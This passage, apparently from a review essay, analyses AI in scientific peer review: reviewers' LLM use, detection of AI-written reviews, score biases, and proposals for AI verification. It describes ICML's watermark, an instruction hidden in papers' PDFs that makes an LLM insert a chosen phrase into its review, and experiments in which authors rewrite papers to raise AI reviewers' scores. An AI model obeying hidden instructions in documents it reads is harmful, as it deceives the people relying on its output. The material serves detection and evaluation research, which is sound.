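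Authors who receive private comments from an AI system are also unusually well placed to oversee it. They understand the work and lose out if they ignore a real error, while a false alarm takes them only the time needed to dismiss it. Andreas and colleagues warn authors that the tool sometimes flags correct statements and misses real flaws, and make them responsible for checking its comments. A reviewer with five unfamiliar papers has the same responsibility but knows less about the work and has less to lose if the comments are wrong.

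### Checking, time and responsibility

Chen, Zhong and colleagues surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received AI comments on their reviews in the ICLR 2025 trial. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (2026) reports that the reviewers found the comments relevant but questioned their substance. They welcomed help in making their criticisms clearer but resisted comments that challenged their authority to evaluate the paper.

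One participant shared an email that contains an example of a welcome comment. The reviewer had complained that a paper ignored several earlier studies. The AI only asked the reviewer which aspects of those studies mattered, and did not judge whether the complaint was fair.

Reviewers who accept an AI system's help with wording and resist its help with substance have some protection when it is wrong about the science, but they lose much of the benefit when it is right. If they dismiss every challenge without checking it, they will also dismiss the correct ones.

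Checking AI output takes time, and the evidence on whether LLMs still save reviewers time is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT helped reviewers summarise papers and phrase their judgments but did not shorten the work overall, because they had to verify what it wrote. But in Kim and colleagues' survey after ICML 2026, reviewers and area chairs who used LLMs generally said they had spent less time and written better reviews.

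Part of the difference may come from what people used the LLMs for. The most common use that ICML reviewers reported was polishing text they had written (73.8%), followed by understanding the paper (66.5%) and reviewing related work (37.5%). Polished text is easy to check, because reviewers know what they meant to say. But a reviewer can only check an LLM's explanation of a method by reading the method, which is the work they were hoping to shorten. Saving a lot of time on this kind of task could therefore be a sign that the reviewer checked less.

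The 1,486 people who answered the ICML survey were at most about 7% of the conference's reviewers and chairs. Those who found LLMs unhelpful had probably stopped using them, so satisfied people would be overrepresented among the users. Many non-users said they had little need for an LLM or objected to using one on principle. Most respondents supported using LLMs for tasks such as polishing but were more cautious about letting them assess a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Some had used them in forbidden ways, often blaming their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed.

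ICML made reviewers fully responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they used, and threatened to discipline anyone whose review contained hallucinated content. Research on other kinds of writing suggests that people may not feel this responsibility as strongly as the rule assumes. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which AI help generally reduced people's sense of ownership, although the effect depended on factors such as when the AI became involved. They also describe an "AI ghostwriter" effect, in which people do not see themselves as having written AI-generated text but do not credit the AI either. A reviewer who felt this way might pass on a criticism they would not have made or defended themselves. The rule lets a conference punish a reviewer for an invented reference, but it can do little to deter unchecked criticisms that are merely wrong, because few people would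 find out.

### From preferred to more accurate

People's preference for AI reviews is evidence of accuracy only if they could recognise a wrong criticism and cared about it when choosing. The Harvard editors could rarely have recognised one without the papers. AAAI authors could, at least for claims about their own work, but their feelings about the verdict may also have influenced their answers. The University of Texas at Austin's notice for the AAAI survey, *Assessing the Quality of Human- and AI-Generated Peer Reviews at AAAI 2026* (2025), describes a comparison of "usefulness and factual accuracy", but for accuracy the questionnaire recorded whether respondents thought a review was right.

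Former editors probably saw something more than extra words in the AI reviews. They preferred the AI reviews 87% of the time, while in the padding experiment, a review with nothing useful added beat the original 64% of the time. These figures are only loosely comparable, because each evaluator in the padding experiment saw only one version, and a small bias can decide more comparisons when two reviews appear side by side.

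The count of wrong claims is better evidence than any of the preferences because it compares the reviews' claims with the papers themselves. By that measure, the AI reviews had about a third of the human error rate. Yet AAAI respondents thought the AI reviews made more technical errors than the human ones. Opus 4.8 is a newer model than GPT-5, which may explain some of the disagreement. Another possible reason is that King and Worthington measured errors as a share of claims, while someone reading a review notices the number of errors. At the Harvard rates, an AI review with 40 claims would contain about 2.2 wrong ones and a human review with 10 claims about 1.6, so the AI review would contain more errors despite its lower error rate.

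King and Worthington counted a claim as wrong only if the paper contained evidence against it, so a false statement about the literature or a mistaken objection to a statistical method might not count as wrong. The measure also ignores omissions. A review that praised a paper's clear writing but missed the error in its main theorem could have no claims counted as wrong.

Tests with planted errors fill part of this gap. The AAAI-26 system found 76% of the planted correctness errors, whereas only one of 79 human reviews at another conference caught a planted flaw. The papers and errors were different, so these figures don't fairly measure how much better AI is than people. Together with the Harvard count, however, they make it likely that good AI reviews now find more technical errors than typical human reviews do, as AAAI authors believed. No comparable evidence supports the AI's judgment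 of significance, which respondents at AAAI criticised most.

Even an accurate preference may be the wrong guide to choosing a system, because the best review depends on who has to check it. CMU compared its own tool with two others on 78 papers. The competitor that made the most points averaged 18.6 per paper, of which 57.6% met the benchmark's standard, or about eleven good points and eight bad ones. CMU's tool averaged 4.7 points, of which 95.5% met the standard, or about 4.5 good points and almost no bad ones. An author who can dismiss bad points quickly might reasonably prefer the longer list, but an area chair who can't tell them apart from good ones would be better off with the shorter one. If authors did prefer the longer list, a conference that relied on a survey of them would choose the wrong tool for its area chairs.

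The EMNLP 2026 study by the University of Texas at Austin could measure accuracy more directly, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. If the study asks authors for their opinions, it will have the same weakness as the AAAI survey. In a stronger design, individual criticisms from AI and human reviews would be rewritten in a common style, and paid specialists would check each one against the paper without knowing its source.

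## Detection of AI-written reviews

Researchers who compare AI and human reviews normally know which is which, but conferences often don't, because reviewers submit AI-written reviews under their own names. The three main ways to measure how often this happens are to estimate how much of a large body of reviews AI wrote, to classify each review by its wording, and to hide phrases in the papers that an LLM will copy into its review. These methods count different things, and their measurements for reviews written under ICML 2026's ban on LLMs range from 1.5% to about half.

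### Estimating AI text across a whole conference

LLMs use some words far more often than people do. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, compared reviews with reference texts by experts and by AI to estimate how much of the reviews an LLM had written or substantially changed. The method treats the reviews as a mixture of two kinds of text. If a word w has frequency H(w) in the experts' texts and A(w) in the AI texts, and a fraction α of the new text comes from AI, the word's expected frequency in the new text is

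(1 − α)H(w) + αA(w).

Suppose "meticulous" appears once per 10,000 words in human reviews, 11 times in AI reviews and twice in the new ones. Then α is (2 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 10%. A single word can become fashionable for other reasons, so the method uses the whole vocabulary. In its simplest form, it picks the α that makes the observed word counts n(w) most likely, by maximising

Σ n(w) log[(1 − α)H(w) + αA(w)].

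For ICLR 2024 and three conferences in 2023, all after the release of ChatGPT, the estimates ranged from 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews. An estimate of 10% could mean that one reviewer in ten submitted a fully AI-written review, or that every reviewer had an LLM rewrite a tenth of theirs. A conference can therefore use such an estimate to follow a trend, but not to accuse individual reviewers of using an LLM.

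In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) applied the same method to single reviews and called a review LLM-aided if its α was above 15%. By that standard, 26.7% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were LLM-aided, nearly double the share a year earlier, compared with 3.3% of papers. The label is less reliable than an estimate for a whole conference, because a review of a few hundred words contains few of the words that distinguish AI text. The AI reference texts came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the method probably misses some text by other models. It could also mistake human writing for AI text if people pick up words that LLMs use often.

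### Classifying one review at a time

The best-known figure for AI-written reviews comes from Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector classified 15,899 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half of all reviews. As a check, Emi ran the detector on reviews from 2022. It classified none as fully AI-generated and misclassified about one in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited.

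Pangram benefits if conferences worry about AI-written reviews, and Emi's post ends by urging them to adopt AI detection. Still, the check is good evidence that the detector rarely mistakes unaided human writing for AI writing. It can't show how the detector classifies human reviews polished by an LLM, a use ICLR allowed, because hardly any such reviews existed in 2022.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They had LLMs polish 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and write new reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input. This gave them 50,156 reviews for comparing five detectors. The table shows how often the two commercial detectors labelled a review "AI". Its figures for reviews involving an LLM come from the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more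 varied prompts.

| How the review was written | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| By a person alone | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| By a person, then polished by an LLM | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| By an LLM, from the paper and a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| By an LLM, from the paper and detailed reviewing advice | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| By an LLM, from the paper and the official guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

(Both detectors can also answer "mixed". The table does not count those answers as "AI".)

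The error rate in the second row is a serious problem for a conference that allows polishing but punishes AI-written reviews. If reviewers polished 10,000 reviews within the rules, about 300 would lead to false accusations. Pangram's error rate also varied from 0.5% to 5.5% depending on which LLM did the polishing, so reviewers who followed the same rules would face different risks. A complete ban avoids these false accusations because polishing then breaks the rules too. But Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human-written, so a conference relying on it would miss most of the reviews that broke the ban through polishing.

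Saha and colleagues argue that Pangram's 21% may overstate how many ICLR reviews were fully AI-generated. Reviews carefully polished with an LLM can't explain much of that figure. If a detector flags a share f of all reviews, catches a share t of the fully AI-generated ones and wrongly flags a share u of the rest, the true share of fully AI-generated reviews is (f − u)/(t − u). In the test, Pangram caught 98.3% of fully AI-generated reviews and wrongly flagged 3.1% of carefully polished ones. At those rates, even if all the remaining ICLR reviews had been polished with an LLM, the true share would be (0.21 − 0.031)/(0.983 − 0.031), or about 19%.

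Less careful polishing could explain more of the "AI" labels. When the LLM also had the paper, or had no explicit instruction to preserve the content, it sometimes added new points to the review. Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews "AI". If 30% of ICLR's reviewers had polished their reviews this way, that would account for about 6 of the 21 percentage points. The added points are also a concern because reviewers who don't reread the result closely may submit criticisms they never made.

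The third row of the table raises the biggest doubt about the 21%. If a reviewer reads a paper, notes its main problems and asks an LLM to expand the notes, the review will almost always be labeled "AI". The 21% is probably a fair estimate of the share of reviews written mostly by an LLM, but it is weak evidence of how many reviewers let an LLM decide what was wrong with the paper.

Tailoring detectors to peer review did not solve the problem. Open-source detectors mostly measure how predictable a text is to a language model, and the best of them, Fast-DetectGPT, found only about 70% of the fully AI-generated reviews in the harder test. Taking the contents of the reviewed paper into account helped it find slightly more, but raised its false positive rate on AI-polished reviews from 4.6% to 9.5%. Saha and colleagues also trained a classifier on the reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.4% of reviews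 polished by LLMs included in its training data, but 11.5% of those polished by one LLM that was not included. Conferences would have to keep retraining such a classifier as new models came out.

ICLR's rules for its 2026 conference required reviewers to disclose LLM use, and ICLR (2025) announced that detectors would serve only to select reviews for a closer look. ICLR (2026) later reported running two detectors on all of its more than 75,000 reviews. When both classified a review as entirely LLM-generated, the organisers told the area chair, who could consider this when judging the review's quality. ICLR did not want to penalise reviewers whose judgments were sound just because an LLM had helped them write.

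If two detectors each wrongly flag 3% of polished reviews and their errors are independent, only 0.09% of those reviews will be flagged by both. But detectors trained on similar text could well have correlated errors, as AI reviewers do.

### A watermark with a known error rate

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that does not depend on how people write. The organisers draw a phrase at random from a long list and add an instruction to the paper's PDF, hidden from human readers, that tells an LLM to include the phrase in its review. They then check the submitted review for the phrase.

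The random draw makes it possible to limit false positives. Suppose the list contains N phrases and a human-written review contains m of them. The organisers' choice did not depend on the reviewer, so the chance that they chose one of those m phrases is m/N. For many reviews, the chance of even one false flag, called the family-wise error rate, is at most the sum of these chances. One of Rao and colleagues' lists has 109,989 invented citations. If a set of human-written reviews contained 100 of them in total, the chance of any false flag would be at most 100/109,989, or about 0.1%.

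If the total is too high, the organisers set aside the most common phrases, or the reviews that contain the most phrases, before they look at which phrase went with which paper. A standard correction for multiple tests would divide the permitted error equally among the reviews. With 10,000 reviews and a permitted error of 5%, each review would have a permitted error of 0.0005%. A single matching phrase has a probability of 0.0009%, which is above that limit, so the test could never flag anything.

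On average across several LLMs, 98.6% of reviews contained the invented citation when the researchers hid the instruction using the most reliable method. The test produced no false positives on more than 10,000 reviews of papers without a watermark.

ICML 2026 drew two phrases per paper from a list of 170,000 and looked for both in the paper's reviews. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false flag among the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy. A short calculation gives a similar figure. If a human-written review contains eight of the listed phrases, the chance that both chosen phrases are among them is (8 × 7)/(170,000 × 169,999), or about one in 500 million. Multiplying by 53,000 gives about 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

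By comparison, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% would wrongly flag about 265 of 53,000 human-written reviews. Even at the rate of 1 in 10,000 that Pangram claims for unaided human writing, it would wrongly flag about five. Unlike the watermark's mistakes, a detector's may also fall repeatedly on the same people, since someone whose natural style resembles an LLM's will write that way in every review.

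However, its guarantee covers only coincidental matches. A reviewer could have noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it in the review, so ICML also had a person check every flagged case.

### How ICML enforced its ban

ICML flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed to work without LLMs. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that 398 of them were reciprocal reviewers, meaning authors who had to review as a condition of submitting. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers for which they were the designated reviewers. The other 108 had no active submission that depended on their reviewing. (The organisers' first announcement wrongly described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, and they corrected it on 26 March.)

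ICML deleted all the flagged reviews, which left some area chairs looking for replacements. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool, along with all their reviews, because it had flagged more than half of the reviews each had written. The organisers did not use ordinary AI-text detectors to flag reviews, and they did not judge the quality of the reviews they flagged. They had not imposed the ban on anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy.

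These penalties were harsh, especially for innocent co-authors who lost a paper because of one person's review. When penalties are this severe, a very low false positive rate matters more than catching every violation.

ICML clearly did not catch every violation. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most of the LLMs followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. At that rate, a reviewer who submitted LLM-written reviews of five papers would typically have had four flagged. But about 90% of the reviewers ICML caught had no more than half of their reviews flagged. Either most of them had used an LLM's text for only some of their papers, or the watermark missed many more reviews in practice than in the tests. The method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, so it may have caught fewer reviews.

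### Why the measures of compliance disagree

Kim and colleagues report two other measures of LLM use under the conservative policy. Both are much higher than the watermark's:

| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 1.5% of about 53,000 reviews | Reviews containing both hidden phrases |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of 732 reviewers | People who said they had used an LLM for any part of reviewing |
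| Pangram | 47.8% of reviews, estimated from a sample | Reviews classified as AI-generated or mixed |

The watermark detects LLM use only when a reviewer gives the conference's PDF to an LLM and the phrases end up in the submitted review. Someone who only asks an LLM to polish a paragraph may never give it the PDF, and polishing was the most common use reviewers reported.

The same test flagged about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy. ICML did not punish these reviewers, who were allowed to give an LLM the paper and have it polish their text. The ban may have roughly halved this kind of use, although some of the difference could come from which reviewers chose each policy.

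The survey's 22.5% is a share of reviewers, so someone who used an LLM once, on one of five papers, counts as a user. The survey excluded reviewers whom ICML had already caught, who made up about 4.6% of reviewers under the conservative policy. Including them would raise the 22.5% to about 26%. Reviewers with awards for good reviewing were overrepresented, but reweighting the answers raised the 22.5% only to 23.3%. The larger problem is that people may not admit to breaking a rule, even anonymously.

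Pangram's figure is the hardest to explain because it is twice the share of reviewers who reported using an LLM in the survey. If reviewers used LLMs for only some of their papers, the share of reviews involving an LLM should be lower than the share of reviewers who used one. Under-reporting in the survey is probably one reason for the gap. Pangram may also detect help that reviewers did not think of as LLM use, since the ban allowed ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, some of which now contain LLMs. Even among reviewers who had asked for the ban, Pangram classified 41% of reviews as AI-generated or mixed.

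Probably at least a fifth of reviewers therefore broke the ban, and the watermark caught a small fraction of them. The watermark is the only measure reliable enough to justify punishing an individual, but it gives a very poor estimate of how common LLM use is.

The survey also shows which rules reviewers broke under the permissive policy. Of the 425 respondents, 24.2% had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16.2% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. In addition, 40.7% had used one to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention. No detector can distinguish these uses from polishing based on the final text.

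### Do AI-assisted reviews give higher scores?

Researchers can compare the scores of reviews they have labelled as AI-assisted with those of other reviews. Latona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. According to Rao and colleagues, these reviews often gave higher scores than human-written ones. Emi found the same pattern at ICLR 2026. But *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a blog post from the time, mentions earlier community analyses in which AI-generated reviews were harsher.

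AI-assisted reviewers gave higher scores on average, but this does not show that they let AI judge the paper. Emi argues that it does, because reviewers who used AI only to reword their opinions should give the same scores on average as everyone else. However, reviewers who are less sure of themselves might be both more lenient and more likely to want help with writing. AI-assisted reviewers may also have reviewed better papers.

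Sharma and colleagues show how misleading such comparisons can be. In their ICLR data from 2024 and 2025, the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10 were:

| | Human review | LLM-aided review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-aided paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

LLM-aided reviewers seem to favour LLM-aided papers by an extra 0.38 points. Adjusting for the papers' subject areas left this gap almost unchanged. But when Sharma and colleagues compared LLM-aided and human reviews of the same paper, across 10,945 papers that had both, the gap shrank to 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant.

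LLM-aided reviewers appeared to favour LLM-aided papers mostly because they were lenient toward weak papers in general. They scored weak papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviewers did, but were no more generous to strong ones. LLM-aided papers benefited from this leniency more often because they made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest.

Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers. Even for human-written papers, LLM-aided reviews scored 0.24 points higher, but this may be because lenient reviewers used LLMs more. The comparison also used final scores, recorded after reviewers had seen each other's opinions. ICML's paper-level randomised trial was not precise enough to show whether LLM use raises scores. A difference of 0.24 points would be about 0.14 on ICML's shorter scale, which is inside the range from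 −0.11 to 0.23 implied by the trial.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers by itself. At ICLR 2025, it rated human-written papers 1.62 points higher than the human reviewers did, and gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7 regardless of quality. The 0.24-point advantage in real LLM-aided reviews is much smaller, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that people moderate the LLM's leniency. That may be true of most reviewers, but the average would also be 0.24 points higher if 15% of LLM-aided reviewers had copied scores like GPT-4o's without checking them and the other 85% had used an LLM only for wording.

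By the same 15% threshold, 49% of area chairs' meta-reviews at ICLR 2025 were LLM-aided. Among papers with similar scores in the same subject area, an LLM-aided meta-review was associated with 24% higher odds of acceptance, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. But when GPT-4o wrote meta-reviews itself, it recommended accepting only 44 of 230 papers, of which the conference accepted 107. The area chairs were therefore probably not just following the LLM's recommendation. They may have decided first and then used an LLM more often to write up acceptances than rejections.

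### Finding AI use without knowing who checked

Someone overseeing reviewers mainly needs to know whether a person tested the AI's claims before submitting them. Pangram will probably give the same label to a reviewer who spends a day on a proof and has an LLM turn the notes into a review as to one who asks the LLM for a verdict and never opens the paper. Reviewers can also repeat an LLM's unchecked opinion in their own words. And they can fail to check a proof without using AI, as the reviewers who vouched for the planted flaw in Shah's experiment apparently did.

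Reviewers' own accounts are reassuring but hard to confirm. In the ICML survey, 83.7% of those who had used an LLM said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, and 82.6% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews, but nobody compared these answers with what the reviewers had actually checked.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, which applies to the 2027 conference, requires anyone who uses an LLM to write or edit part of a review to disclose this and to submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the LLM. Authors don't see this material, but senior area chairs and program chairs may use it to check the quality of reviews. ICLR treats a large mismatch between the original assessment and the final review as misrepresentation and may respond by rejecting all of the reviewer's own papers.

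This record is more useful for oversight than a detector's label, if reviewers fill it in honestly. Suppose a reviewer writes in the original assessment that the experiments are weak, then adds in the final review that the main proof is wrong. The senior area chair can see that the objection to the proof came later, perhaps from the LLM, and ask the reviewer which step fails and how they confirmed it.

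## Theory and proposals for dividing the work between people and AI

ICLR's disclosure rule lets a senior area chair ask how a reviewer confirmed a claim, but someone still has to confirm it, and conferences don't have enough experts to check everything. In *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, You, Cao and Gurevych (2026) built a small mathematical model of this shortage and used it to argue that AI should test papers' claims instead of imitating reviews. Two of the three list an affiliation with CSPaper, an AI reviewing service.

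### How a shortage of checking weakens scores

In the model, each paper has a true scientific value T, and the conference gives it a score S. You et al. call the correlation between S and T the conference's "truth-coupling", written ρ. If ρ is 1, the scores rank papers perfectly, and if it is 0, they contain no information about quality.

Reviewers check a fraction q of the papers carefully and learn T. They judge the rest by proxies, such as a small benchmark gain or impressive-looking maths, and arrive at T + Δ. The error Δ averages zero across papers and is unrelated to T. The ratio r = Var(Δ)/Var(T) measures the size of the proxy errors relative to the real differences between papers.

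How many papers reviewers can check depends on the expert time available:

q = min(1, 1/Λ), where Λ = RC/B.

R is the number of claims that arrive, C is the expert time needed to settle one claim, and B is the total expert time available. You et al. call Λ "verification pressure". They define C as c/κ, where c is the expert time one check takes and κ, between 0 and 1, is how decisive the check is.

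They then write the score as S = qT + (1 − q)(T + Δ), which simplifies to T + (1 − q)Δ. This gives the coupling law:

ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r).

Suppose a conference receives 20,000 papers with one main claim each. A check takes 8 hours and has a κ of 0.8, so C is 10 hours. Reviewers have 100,000 hours for checking, so Λ is 2 and they can check half the papers. If r is 5, ρ is 1/√(1 + 0.25 × 5), or 0.67.

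However, the formula does not quite match the situation it describes. It gives every paper a reduced proxy error, whereas in that situation half the papers have no error and the other half have the full error. The variance of the error in the scores is then (1 − q)Var(Δ), and the law becomes ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)r). The table compares the two versions.

| | Papers checked | ρ, published law | ρ, corrected law |
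|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 papers | 50% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 40,000 papers | 25% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 40,000 papers, and AI cuts the cost of a check by three-quarters | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Both versions of the law support the main point, that scores become less informative when reviewers check fewer papers. But to reach a ρ of 0.9 with r at 5, a conference's reviewers would have to check 78% of papers under the published law and 95% under the corrected one.

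Nobody has measured ρ at a real conference, but the duplicate committees at NeurIPS 2021 suggest an upper limit. If their errors were independent, the correlation of about 0.58 between their scores would equal ρ², so ρ would be about 0.76. Any shared errors would make the true ρ lower.

### When polishing pays better than research

The second part of the model concerns authors. An author has one unit of effort, puts a share e into sound research and the rest into making the paper look good, and chooses e to maximise

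f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e).

Here f(e) is the reward for sound research, which rises with effort but at a diminishing rate, and γ is the reward for polishing a paper that nobody checks. The author does best where the extra reward from a little more research, f′(e), equals the return on polish, (1 − q)γ. If that return is at least f′(0), the reward from the first bit of research, the author does best by doing no real research.

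For example, let f(e) = 2e − e², so f′(e) = 2 − 2e, and let γ = 2. When reviewers check half the papers, the return on polish is 1 and the author puts half their effort into research. When reviewers check a quarter, the return is 1.5 and the author puts a quarter of their effort into research. If AI writing tools then raise γ to about 2.7 while reviewers still check a quarter of the papers, the return on polish rises to 2, which equals f′(0), and research effort falls to zero.

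This condition contains neither ρ nor r. You et al. conclude that a prestigious conference could be close to collapse while its scores still look reliable. They also call collapse mathematically inevitable if claims and the ease of imitating good work keep growing exponentially while checking capacity stays fixed.

That conclusion is much too strong. However many papers arrive, the return on polish can never exceed γ, so authors always do some research if γ is below f′(0). Research can therefore collapse only if γ rises to at least f′(0). The collapse can also be gradual. In the example above, effort declines steadily to zero, whereas one of the paper's figures suggests a sudden drop.

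A bigger problem is the assumption that polish takes time away from research. In an experiment by Baumann and colleagues, having an LLM rewrite a paper cost about 25 cents. At that price, an author can have a paper polished and still spend all their time on research. Cheap polish would probably make scores noisier, but it might not make authors do worse science.

The assumption that matters most for hard-to-verify work is that a careful check reveals all of T. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) sorts ten common review criteria by how much evidence is available when a conference makes its decisions. It finds relatively reliable evidence for only one, whether the paper reports everything it should. Evidence on soundness, methods, coverage of the literature, reproducibility and ethics is limited, and the paper considers the right answer unavailable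 for novelty, significance, fit and clarity. Suppose that 40% of the variance of Δ comes from judgments that no check can settle. Then ρ is only 1/√(1 + 0.4 × 5), or 0.58, even if reviewers check every paper, and making checks easier cannot raise it.

### AI that produces evidence

To illustrate their proposal, You and colleagues describe a paper that reports a gain of half a percentage point on the image benchmark ImageNet. An AI system that imitates reviewers might praise the paper's novelty and complain about missing citations. Under the proposal, the AI would instead rerun the experiment with different random seeds and settings and give the results to the human reviewers.

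An example shows why this could help. Suppose results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the authors try 20 versions of a method that has no real benefit. The best of the 20 will look about 0.75 points better on average, and a reviewer who sees only the paper cannot tell this gain from a real one. Five fresh runs of that version would usually show an average gain close to zero.

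The proposal also includes AI systems that link each main claim to its evidence, look for badly configured baselines, and search for counterexamples to theoretical claims. Authors would name one primary claim and explain how to verify it. Conferences would reserve their most thorough checks for papers that passed a first screening and audit a random sample after acceptance. The results from planted errors support this division of work, since AI systems find technical errors better than they judge significance, and a person can often confirm a reported error quickly.

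One objection, which You and colleagues call credible, is that human scores are still the best evidence available on questions that no test can settle. They answer that an AI system trained on those scores would also learn the reviewers' blind spots. This answer is convincing for soundness, where a better standard exists, but for significance there may be nothing better to train on than the average opinion of many reviewers.

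Conferences could also end up favoring whatever the AI can test. A paper with a small, reproducible benchmark gain would pass more easily than one with an unusual theory and preliminary experiments. Checks can also become formalities. You et al. cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 in which an LLM helped authors comply with a checklist, but authors could fool it with invented justifications. They prefer tests that run code and leave a log, which are harder to fake, but they admit that tests requiring a lot of computing power could disadvantage authors who have little.

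### Tests before automation

Baumann and colleagues argue that conferences should not automate reviewing until AI systems preserve the variety of expert opinion and authors cannot easily raise their scores without improving the science. If the same AI system reviews every paper, its mistakes affect all of them, and a trick that fools it works for any paper.

To test the second condition, they gave an LLM the source files of 60 ICLR 2026 papers and an AI review of each, and had it rewrite the papers without any new experiments. They tried 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models. On average, AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. The LLM mostly changed the style, adding words such as "robust" and "typically", though it sometimes added interpretations that the results did not support.

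The experiment compared only AI scores, so it does not show that AI reviewers are easier to fool than people. NeurIPS evaluators gave padded reviews higher marks, so human reviewers might also prefer the rewritten papers. But the rewrites worked on all three reviewing models, which supports the worry that one trick could work everywhere.

Before an AI reviewer is deployed, Baumann and colleagues want tests against manipulation, an acceptable rate of false alarms, and public disclosure of the reviewer's instructions and model versions. Disclosure makes manipulation easier, because authors could test manipulations on a copy of the reviewer. But they can already do this with similar public models, so secrecy would give little protection.

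The main drawback of waiting is that ordinary reviewing continues in the meantime, with few checks and plenty of undisclosed LLM use. Baumann and colleagues respond that they object to replacing human judgment but not to helping reviewers, and that untested systems could make matters worse. Their position still allows tools that only point to possible errors for a person to confirm. Test results also go out of date. The three reviewing models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a conference would have to repeat the tests for each new version.

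### If AI reviews are already better

King and Worthington think AI reviews are already good enough for journals to reconsider their policies. They base this on the blind comparisons in which AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts and contained fewer wrong claims. Most journals get worse human reviews than these, so the advantage over ordinary reviewing should be larger. They see possible gains in speed, quality and civility, along with "concerning downsides".

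They acknowledge that they did not measure what would happen if journals collectively switched to AI reviewing. This is a serious gap because authors would adapt. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 200 of which contain a serious error, and its AI reviewer always finds the same 70% of such errors. It catches 140 in the first year. By the next year, authors run the same AI on their papers before submitting. If they fix everything it finds, the journal receives only 60 flawed papers, and the AI catches none of them.

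The papers are much better in this case, but the journal's AI review can no longer distinguish a sound paper from a flawed one, because the remaining errors are those the AI misses. The outcome is worse if authors reword the faulty passages until the AI stops flagging them, because all 200 flawed papers then reach the journal and get clean reports.

King and Worthington studied papers whose authors had no reason to write for an AI reviewer, so their results can't show how well AI reviews would work once authors began to do so. A journal that used AI both to give authors feedback and to decide what to publish would need a different check for its publication decisions.

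### AI checks as a policy with stated assumptions

In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) does not want to ban AI from reviewing either. In a blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, she notes that the journal TMLR used to take about 60 days to get 500 submissions and now takes 19. She worries that any automated check draws attention to whatever it measures, and so changes the research that people do.

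She separates checks of basic integrity, such as whether references exist and the code reproduces the reported numbers, from checks that supposedly measure scientific quality. She found that 23 of 40 recent papers on AI and scientific evaluation linked signals a machine can detect to research quality, and she argues that these links are often weak. For example, if test data leaked into a model's training, the model may beat its rivals in every replication even though the claimed improvement is false. A real improvement may also fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small.

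Hullman asks developers to state what a signal is supposed to reveal, which decision it should affect, and how it could fail. The table applies her headings to an AI system that looks for errors in proofs, a check she does not discuss.

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| What reviewers want to know | Whether the main theorem follows from its assumptions |
| Signal | The AI identifies a step that fails and gives a counterexample |
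| Decision | The area chair asks a specialist to check that step |
| Assumption | On papers like this one, the AI flags faulty steps more often than sound ones |
| Possible failure | The step is wrong but easy to repair |
| Likely misreading | Reviewers treat a report without flags as proof that the theorem is sound |
| Likely adaptation | Authors rewrite proofs until the AI stops flagging them |

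She also proposes a stricter standard based on decision theory. A signal has value only if it could change the best decision. Suppose 95% of reported effects point in the right direction, and a failed replication lowers that to 85%. The best guess about the direction stays the same, so the replication has no value for that decision. If it also lowers the chance that the effect is large from 60% to 30%, it has value for deciding whether to call the effect large. Hullman found a similar pattern when she applied the method to a model fitted to psychology studies. Replication and statistical significance helped identify results with a high signal-to-noise ratio, but not those with the right direction.

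Baumann and colleagues require only that authors cannot trivially manipulate an AI reviewer. Hullman criticises them for demanding a reviewer that nobody can game, which she considers impossible, but that is a stricter condition than theirs. A conference can measure how much a 25-cent rewrite raises scores and choose the system whose scores rise least. Hullman's approach lacks this kind of test, which it needs because developers can state all their assumptions clearly and still be wrong.

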